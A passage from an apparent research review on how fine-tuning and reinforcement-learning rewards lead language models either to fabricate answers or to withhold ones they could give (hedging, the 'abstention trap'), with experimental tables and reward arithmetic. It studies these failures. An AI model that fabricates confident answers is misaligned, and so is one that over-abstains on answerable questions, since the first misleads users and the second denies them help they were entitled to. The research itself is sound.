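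Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", the single distribution of replies that, if used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. For a set of birthdays the model doesn't know, the blind guess under log loss is the mix of dates in the listed responses, spread roughly evenly over the year. If the listed response to all of them is "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know". They hypothesize that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

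They tested it on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, by changing only the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. One set of tests used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were still evenly spread.

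Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25 per cent on each letter. The other model moved towards 50 per cent on B and 50 per cent on C, even when the right answer was A or D.

The tests on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, come closer to the conjecture. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and give the true answer to the rest abstained more often instead. Kang and colleagues also trained a control model on the same number of "I don't know" responses, but assigned them to questions regardless of familiarity. Its abstention rate did not vary with familiarity, so seeing abstentions in training was not enough to teach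 the model when to abstain.

These results support a version of the conjecture. A model trained to give specific answers to questions it can't answer learns to do the same for other questions of that sort. But the same process can teach it to abstain, so fabrication depends on the response that the training data attach to an unknown fact, and including the fact does not by itself cause it.

### The same penalty taught guessing and abstaining

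Kang and colleagues repeated the tests with reinforcement learning, using the PPO algorithm. In every run, the reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −3 in some runs and 0 in others. On MMLU, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E.

A blind choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

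A blind guess earns more than −3 but less than 0 on average. A model that knows nothing about the answer should therefore guess in the runs where abstaining earns −3, and abstain in the runs where it earns 0. A model with partial knowledge should answer in the first case if it has any chance of being right, but in the second only if that chance is above 60 per cent.

The models behaved as expected from the arithmetic. As MMLU questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random more often, while models that lost nothing abstained more often. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of −2.95, only slightly better than the −3 for abstaining, but models penalized for abstaining still learned to guess.

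Every run penalised wrong answers equally, including those the model could not have avoided. Whether the model learned to guess or to abstain depended on the reward for abstaining. This also qualifies Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, because low scores discourage made-up answers only if some other reply scores higher. Goldberg suggests a suitable remedy, giving abstaining a reward between those for correct and incorrect answers, but warns that this is hard to get right.

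### When the grader does not know the answer

Long answers are harder to grade than short ones, and trainers often grade them with a reward model, a second language model trained to predict scores. A reward model can also be given claims it cannot check. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model's predictions for unfamiliar answers approached 1, whether those answers were true or false. When all the unfamiliar examples were incorrect, its predictions approached 0.

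Kang and colleagues expected a reward model's overestimates to do more damage than its underestimates, because high scores for claims it can't check reward fabrication, whereas low scores train the language model to leave those claims out. They tested this by training Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of film and book plots. An automated checker, FActScore, split each text into separate claims and looked them up, and each text scored +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one. The checker was too slow to grade every text during reinforcement learning, so they trained reward models to predict the scores.

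One reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which had a lot of knowledge that Llama lacked. This reward model greatly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar texts because its training data included many unfamiliar claims with high scores. The other, which Kang and colleagues call conservative, was trained on texts by Llama itself. Claims unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar to Llama, so they were mostly false and had low scores.

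| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote texts with at least as many true facts as those of the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones. Its writing was less detailed on unfamiliar topics. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning named the two central sisters but got one of the names wrong. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine, which was hedging only if it had learned their names.

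Each of these models was trained for a single task, and the hypothesis covers only questions entirely unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues do not establish how a model behaves when it knows part of the answer, which is the usual case in practice.

### Why models lose facts they knew

The blind guess does not explain why PaLM 2-S forgot facts it had known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare three explanations for that loss. The model may have learned to answer without regard to what it knows, as the conjecture holds. It may have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts may have interfered with old facts that the model represents similarly.

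The researchers first reproduced the loss in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 firmly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other firmly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 per cent while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96 per cent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 11 to 12 percentage points lower after training on both kinds of fact than after training on known facts alone.

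To distinguish between the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training method were the same for both kinds of name. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, in sets ranging from a thousand to a million.

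Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 percentage points after fine-tuning on a million facts about places with realistic names, such as Bergadena. When the places had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries with invented or random ones made little difference, so the damage came from the place names. If the model had learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant information, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses, because it had no more information about Loc_fcfb46ee than about Bergadena. If it had run out of capacity, a million facts of either kind should have caused large losses.

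The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each recombined name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

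| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss grew with similarity, which the researchers had measured in advance. This is good evidence for interference, but all of it comes from questions about which country a place is in, and the main results come from a small model.

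### An associative-memory account

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which stores pairs of items so that one retrieves the other. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector k_x, its key. Each answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of one product u·kᵀ for every stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is

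s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. It loses a stored fact when another answer starts to score higher than the right one, for example when Greece scores higher than Italy as the country Milan is in.

Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. One step of training with the log loss adds the matrix η(u_Greece − ū)k_Bergadenaᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to the answers. The same step changes every score for Milan. The change in the score of answer y is

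η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way. If the keys have length 1 and their overlap is 0.7, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 70 per cent as much as its score for Bergadena. If the two keys were at right angles, Milan's scores would not change at all.

One such step will rarely be enough to lose a fact. But a million invented places in many different countries push Milan's scores in many directions, and although the pushes partly cancel, the random remainder grows roughly with the square root of their number. The probability of losing a fact depends on the ratio

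m / (η√(S/d))

where m is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one. The smaller the ratio, the more likely the loss. Facts with a small lead should therefore be the first to go. This fits another result from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lost about 21 points on facts it had known only partly and 13 on those it had known firmly.

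The formula does not fit all the measurements if one takes the similarities in the table as the overlaps. For a million random identifiers, S would be at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 recombined names, it could not exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the names. Perhaps the overlaps that matter are much smaller for identifiers than these similarities suggest, or perhaps the account is incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues present it as qualitative and use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much more.

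### How the damage spreads to other questions

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the same kind of loss with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. This let them control what the model knew without a sampling test. They then fine-tuned the model, usually for only three epochs, and tested it on known people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

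When the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were all about unknown people, and those for the other three were all about known people, accuracy on the first attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata also fell, but less. The concentration of unknown facts mattered more than their number. A few unknown examples did severe damage when they were the only examples of their attribute, but much less when the attribute also had known examples.

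Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it answered. This could partly explain the errors, since a model needs the name to retrieve the facts attached to it, but it can't be the whole cause. When the team added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, the losses in accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions shrank substantially, yet the weight on the name in the Wikidata questions fell further.

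The loss of accuracy spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues took tasks that required some reasoning about the invented people and rewrote them to vary the words and the meaning separately. After training on unknown facts in the original task, accuracy fell by 25.6 per cent on that task, by 16.6 per cent on tasks with similar words and a different meaning, and by 6.7 per cent on tasks with the same meaning and different words.

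Shared wording could also explain why PaLM 2-S got worse at kinds of question that were absent from its training data. The questions all followed short templates, such as "Where was [E] founded?" in training and "Who founded [E]?" in the test, so the harm could have spread between them without the model learning a general habit of giving unsupported answers.

### What remains of the conjecture

Part of the conjecture concerns facts that the model already knows. Training on unknown facts makes a model worse at recalling these, at least if it trains for long enough to learn the new ones, and interference explains this better than a habit of fabricating. Zorik Gekhman, the first author of the 2024 study, also co-wrote the 2026 paper that reaches this conclusion. Both papers call such losses "hallucination", but when a model starts placing Milan in Greece, training has corrupted or hidden something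 it knew rather than taught it to speak without knowledge.

The other part concerns questions that the model could never answer, and Kang and colleagues provide the relevant evidence. Kaplan and colleagues tested only known facts. A model that has learned the countries of a million random identifiers might well name a country for the next identifier it sees, and its accuracy on Milan would not reveal this. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues counts against habit as the cause of forgetting, but not against habit as a cause of fabrication, so the two sets of results are compatible.

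Still, neither group compared how often two models fabricate when asked about facts unknown to them, with one fine-tuned only on known facts and the other on known and unknown facts with their true answers. That comparison would settle the matter. The TriviaQA tests changed the responses to unfamiliar questions but did not include a model fine-tuned without any unfamiliar questions. Such a model would also have had no abstentions to imitate, and might fabricate just as readily. Pretrained models already name a date or a place when a prompt calls for one, so unknown facts in the fine-tuning data may reinforce a tendency that comes from pretraining.

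### Remedies

Most of the proposed remedies protect known facts. The simplest is to stop training early, before the model has learned many of the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that this avoided most of the harm, but they warn that it may work less well when training mixes tasks that need different stopping points. It may also fail when every example of one attribute is unknown, since Dang and colleagues found severe damage after three epochs in that case.

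Filtering out the unknown facts also worked for PaLM 2-S and did not lower its peak accuracy. However, filtering requires a test of what the model knows, which is harder to devise for long texts than for short answers. It also does not prevent all forgetting. In *Gradual Learning* (2024), Li, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts that it already got right some of the time. Of about 34,400 other facts that the model had known firmly, 21 per cent dropped to a lower category of knowledge, although some of these changes reflect chance variation between tests. In a second round of training, they mixed in some of the firmly known facts to limit further forgetting.

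Trainers can also control which parts of the model change. Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with self-distillation, which instead limits changes in the model's output. For self-distillation, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities differed from the copy's.

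| Method, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Updating only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalising changes in the parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

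Updating only the attention layers protected the known facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones, which is fine if the purpose is to teach a format or a style. Larger models kept the known facts only when the updates were confined to a single component of the attention layers. Self-distillation was the only method that let the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old, reducing the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2.

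The success of self-distillation also suggests that large changes to the parameters are not the cause. If they were, penalizing those changes should have worked about as well. In the test with 10,000 recombined place names, matching the copy's probabilities for only the 76 most likely tokens at each point reduced the loss from about 10 points to 3. Matching them for 76 random tokens did not help. The likely tokens are the rival answers, such as the names of other countries, whose scores are disturbed by interference.

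Both approaches also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses where facts appear only in passing. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers changed. The test had 229 questions, so the last two results differ by about two questions.

Dang and colleagues found that the order of the data can also help. They trained a model on unknown facts, followed by a small number of known facts. When the known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. The same examples helped much less when they were shuffled.

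None of these methods teaches a model what to do when it has no answer. In self-distillation, for example, the penalty keeps the new model close to a copy that has learned to answer every question. Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" addresses fabrication directly. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. A model trained on the true answers responded to every question and got 43.0 per cent right. After 50 epochs, the accuracy of the model trained on true answers had fallen to 38.8 per cent. The model trained to abstain answered slightly fewer questions than before but was still right on 61.8 per cent of them.

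At its peak, the model trained to abstain answered about 36 per cent of all the test questions correctly and 22 per cent incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 per cent for the other model. It therefore avoided more than half of the errors but also withheld some answers that it could have got right. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the model trained to abstain scores higher when an error loses more than about a fifth of a point.

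## Does a right-or-wrong reward teach a model to guess?

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, a model never sees the listed answer. When it does not know the answer to a question, it can learn only from the scores of its wrong answers, abstentions and occasional lucky guesses. What it learns depends on how the training method turns those scores into updates.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

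Many recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and calculates each answer's advantage within the group. It makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small.

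The older method, PPO, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes less compute.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, the advantages depend only on the share of the group's answers that are right, p̂. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that they are

right answer: √((1 − p̂)/p̂)  wrong answer: −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

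If half the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If only one in eight is right, as in the earlier birthday example, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive that the update for a whole group equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between two average directions of change, one that makes the right answers more likely and one that makes the wrong answers more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for an evenly split group, 0.33 when one answer in eight is right, and 0 when all eight get the same reward.

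### Eight wrong answers teach nothing

When all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and *POPE* (2026) points out that the grades then produce no update on that question. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy can still move the model slightly.

Groups like this are common. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong. Some trainers discard them. *DAPO* (2025), for example, keeps sampling until every question in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This removes questions that the model always fails, so the most clearly unavoidable errors do not affect the update.

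An impossible task has no right answer, so if "I don't know" also scores as wrong, every reply in a group gets the same reward. GRPO then learns nothing from the task, however often it appears. PPO should learn little from it either, because its value model learns to predict the lowest reward on such tasks, and a wrong answer then scores no worse than predicted.

### One lucky guess

If a model guesses a stranger's birthday at random, about one in 46 groups of eight guesses will include the right date. GRPO then reinforces that date 2.65 times as strongly as it would a right answer in a group where half the answers were right, and it discourages any abstention along with the wrong dates. The update for the whole group is only two-thirds as large as it would be for the half-right group.

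For a fixed fact such as a birthday, this update is partly useful because it teaches the model a correct date it didn't know. But learning facts this way is very slow. In a run that goes through its questions twice, the model would guess right at least once for only about 4 per cent of such birthdays. The update also applies to every token of the reply, so if the model invented a recollection before naming the date, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely too.

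*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides evidence from mathematics that rewarding rare successes can do harm. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, trained on one problem at a time, with ten problems at each of three difficulty levels. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. The model had failed the hard problems in all eight attempts before training. Training on these sometimes helped, but it often lowered accuracy sharply, in some cases below that of the original model.

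In the harmful cases, the rewarded answers often came from faulty reasoning or from none. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only "40", which was correct and earned the full reward. Training on one problem for a whole run exaggerates its influence, and a shortcut in geometry differs from a guess at a date. Still, the results fit the arithmetic, since the damage came from rare rewarded answers, while problems the model never solved caused little change.

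### Answerable questions do most to suppress abstention

A lucky guess is rare, so it can't explain why a model would stop abstaining quickly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a formula that helps to explain this. They use a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question with probability h and abstains otherwise. In a group of n replies, the expected push towards answering is

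(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for answering − average reward for abstaining)

The factor h(1 − h) appears because GRPO can compare answering with abstaining only when a group contains both. It also makes abstaining hard to recover once it has become rare.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the last factor is the chance that an answer is right. This chance is 1/365 for the unknown birthday and 1/4 for a blind choice among four options. At the same h, the push is therefore 91 times as strong for the blind choice as for the birthday, and more than 250 times as strong for a question that the model gets right 70 per cent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward thus discourages abstention mainly through questions that the model has a good chance of answering correctly.

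This affects unknown questions only if an update on one question changes the model's behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov found such an effect when they trained models to judge whether Python functions were correct or buggy. Updates on correct programs also pushed the models towards calling buggy programs correct, and in some runs this lowered the share of bugs the models reported, which later recovered. In the one run that used only buggy programs for training, that share rose from the start. An update on one question could well change whether a model answers or abstains on others in the same way, because "I don't know" is the same reply to every question.

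They also tested abstention on grade-school mathematics, with a model that was right on 70 per cent of the training problems when it answered. The reward was r for a right answer and b for "I don't know". By the formula, training should favour answering as long as 0.7 × r is greater than b. No run that met this condition ended with the model giving up on answering. A right-or-wrong reward is the extreme case, where b is zero.

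### Models trained only on answerable problems

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer scored 1, and everything else, including "I don't know", scored 0.

Before training, the models abstained on a modest share of unanswerable questions, and afterwards they almost stopped abstaining. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30 to 8 per cent. Three of the four models ended with abstention rates below 10 per cent on all three unanswerable test sets. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, never abstained on the mathematical test sets.

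Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with the impossible versions described earlier, on which only "I don't know" scored 1. The table compares each model after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Abstains on altered competition problems | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K, grade-school problems | Accuracy on AMC 23, competition problems |
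|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model hardly changed, but it abstained on about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions when impossible problems made up 30 per cent of its training data. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points, and by more on AMC 23, which has only 40 questions.

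The mixture rewards a model for telling the two kinds of problem apart. If a model could not tell them apart, abstaining would earn 0.1 points on average, while answering would earn 0.9 times its accuracy on answerable problems. A model with accuracy above 11 per cent would then do better by answering everything. In mathematics, the models learned to distinguish the problems, since they abstained on most impossible ones and still solved most of the ordinary ones they had solved before. The factual results are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues did not test the models on answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would also have done well.

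The ordinary runs show the effect of never rewarding abstention. Saying "I don't know" earned no reward on any training problem, and the models carried the habit of answering over to questions where "I don't know" was the only good reply. The runs do not show what happens when training punishes unavoidable errors on impossible tasks, because they contained no such tasks. Some problems were surely too hard for these models, but each had an answer that would have scored 1.

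Only the mixed runs punished unavoidable errors. They included about 4,000 impossible problems on which nearly every substantive answer was scored as wrong, and three of the four models abstained far more afterward. The missing experiment would include the impossible problems but score "I don't know" as 0 on them too. Every reply would then get the same reward, so the models should learn almost nothing from these problems and abstain about as rarely as they do after ordinary training.

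Search agents show a similar loss of abstention. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained to answer questions by searching for information, using GRPO and a reward based on correctness. On 80 questions, accuracy rose from 41 to 51 per cent, but "I don't know" replies fell from 19 to 4 per cent, so wrong answers also rose, from 40 to about 45 per cent. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention.

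### The same penalty with a different reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues compared a right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward more directly in TruthRL. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" scored −1 under the right-or-wrong reward and 0 under the three-way reward. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require the model to combine several facts. They always prompted the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

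When a model abstains on a question it cannot answer and its other sampled answers are wrong, the three-way reward gives the abstention a positive advantage, while the right-or-wrong reward leaves every advantage at zero. In the version of GRPO that Bottman and Oblomkov analyse, the three-way reward's average push towards abstaining on an unknown birthday is 363 times as strong as the push towards guessing under a right-or-wrong reward of 1 and 0.

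With the three-way reward, GRPO can favour abstaining even when the group contains a lucky guess. If a group has one right date, one "I don't know" and six wrong dates, the advantages are +2.33 for the right date, +0.90 for the abstention and −0.54 for each wrong date. Under the right-or-wrong reward, they are +2.65, −0.38 and −0.38. With three-way scoring, GRPO discourages an abstention only if the group contains more right answers than wrong ones, which matches the 50 per cent threshold for these scores.

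Abstention rates during training fit this logic. Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. Under the three-way reward it remained substantial, but the overall rate combined two opposite trends. The share of abstentions rose throughout training in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. The model was learning to abstain more on questions it kept getting wrong and less on questions it could sometimes answer.

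The table gives the averages for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct over the four benchmarks. In the tests with retrieval, the model also received documents from a search, which might not contain the answer.

| Training | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
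| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the right-or-wrong reward cut abstentions from 14.8 per cent of replies to zero. Right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2, more than twice as much. The extra right answers mean that the model had been too cautious on some questions or had got better at answering. Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

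A right-or-wrong reward does not always increase errors. With retrieval, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1 to 47.7 per cent, because training made the model much better at finding answers in the documents, but it still stopped abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also nearly stopped abstaining, and its errors rose both with and without retrieval.

Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. Llama trained to imitate the true answers to the CRAG questions never abstained, and without retrieval it was wrong 75.2 per cent of the time. So a model stops abstaining under either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning when training never favours "I don't know".

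The clearest test for unavoidable errors is a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the trained or untrained models answered correctly, even with retrieval. On these, Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave wrong answers nearly 100 per cent of the time. With the three-way reward, it was wrong on 15.5 per cent and abstained on the rest. Both rewards gave −1 for every wrong answer.

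### The difference between a wrong answer and an abstention

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, making four versions with the two main rewards. In all four, a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. The table below shows the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the value in the second column.

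| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the reward for abstaining rose, the model abstained more and made fewer errors, in the order that the thresholds predict. The biggest change came from the first step, from −1 to −0.5, which cut wrong answers by almost a third and right answers by less than 3 percentage points. A reward of −0.5 is still a penalty, but it was enough that the model lost less by abstaining than by answering wrongly.

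The difference between the scores for abstaining and for being wrong teaches a model whether to guess or abstain when it cannot know the answer. If the difference is zero, unknown questions teach the model almost nothing by themselves, and it follows what it learned from answerable questions, where abstaining scores lower than a right answer. If abstaining scores higher than being wrong, the same wrong answers teach the model to say "I don't know". Kang and colleagues got the same result using paired rewards with PPO, also with a fixed penalty for errors.

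Trainers can also make abstaining score higher than an error by keeping the score for abstaining at 0 and varying the penalty for an error, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does. A penalty of 0 gives the right-or-wrong reward.

The sign of the difference affects training more reliably than its size, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. If seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of 1. A trainer who sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure may therefore be training it with a threshold of 50 per cent.

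## Does credit for abstaining make a model abstain too often?

A model rewarded more for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer may start to withhold answers it could have got right. This is hedging, the opposite failure to fabrication, and it can happen even when the reward sets a sensible threshold for answering.

### Telling justified abstention from hedging

Whether an abstention is justified depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, a model is hedging when it abstains despite having a better than 50 per cent chance of being right. Researchers can check for this by making the model answer the questions on which it abstained. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. In their test, if the threshold for answering is t, the share of withheld answers that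 would have been right should be less than t.

Published results often allow a rough estimate of the share of withheld answers that would have been right, without forcing the model to answer. If training lowers right answers by R percentage points and wrong answers by W, abstentions rise by R + W, and about R/(R + W) of the withheld answers would have been right. This is only approximate because training also changes the answers that the model still gives. A fall in right answers is not enough to show hedging, because a model that stops answering 100 questions, each of which it had a 30 per cent chance of getting right, loses about 30 right answers and avoids about 70 wrong ones.

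An average can also hide hedging. If a model would always be right on 40 questions and always wrong on 60, its average accuracy is 40 per cent, so abstaining on all 100 passes the test at a threshold of 50 per cent, even though 40 of the abstentions are hedges. Detecting these hedges requires forcing the model to answer each question several times.

Signals inside the model may also help in deciding when to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, trained a small classifier on the activity of a few components in each of ten open models. The classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at choosing between answering and abstaining, and it abstained wrongly 2.5 times less often. However, it learned whether a question had an answer, not whether the model knew that answer.

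### How abstention can take over a training run

Under a three-way reward, abstentions always get a positive advantage in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions. This is appropriate when the model can't know the answer, such as a stranger's birthday, but it also happens on questions the model might have learned to answer. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of being right, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no right answer. GRPO then reinforces any abstentions in those groups, so the model attempts fewer answers and has fewer chances to find a right one. Once all eight replies are abstentions, their rewards are equal and learning stops.

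*KARL* documents this "abstention trap" in models trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost accuracy early in training at all three batch sizes tested. At the smallest batch size, 64 questions, it soon abstained on everything.

The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, including those of the remedy that the researchers propose, also called KARL.

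| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

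Compared with the untrained Llama, the three-way model gave 3.8 points fewer right answers and 43.8 points fewer wrong ones. By the rough estimate, only 8 per cent of the extra withheld answers would have been right, so on average the model was not hedging. It mainly missed the chance to learn, since the right-or-wrong reward taught the model to answer many more questions correctly. Had the three-way model learned as much, about 40 per cent of its withheld answers would have been right.

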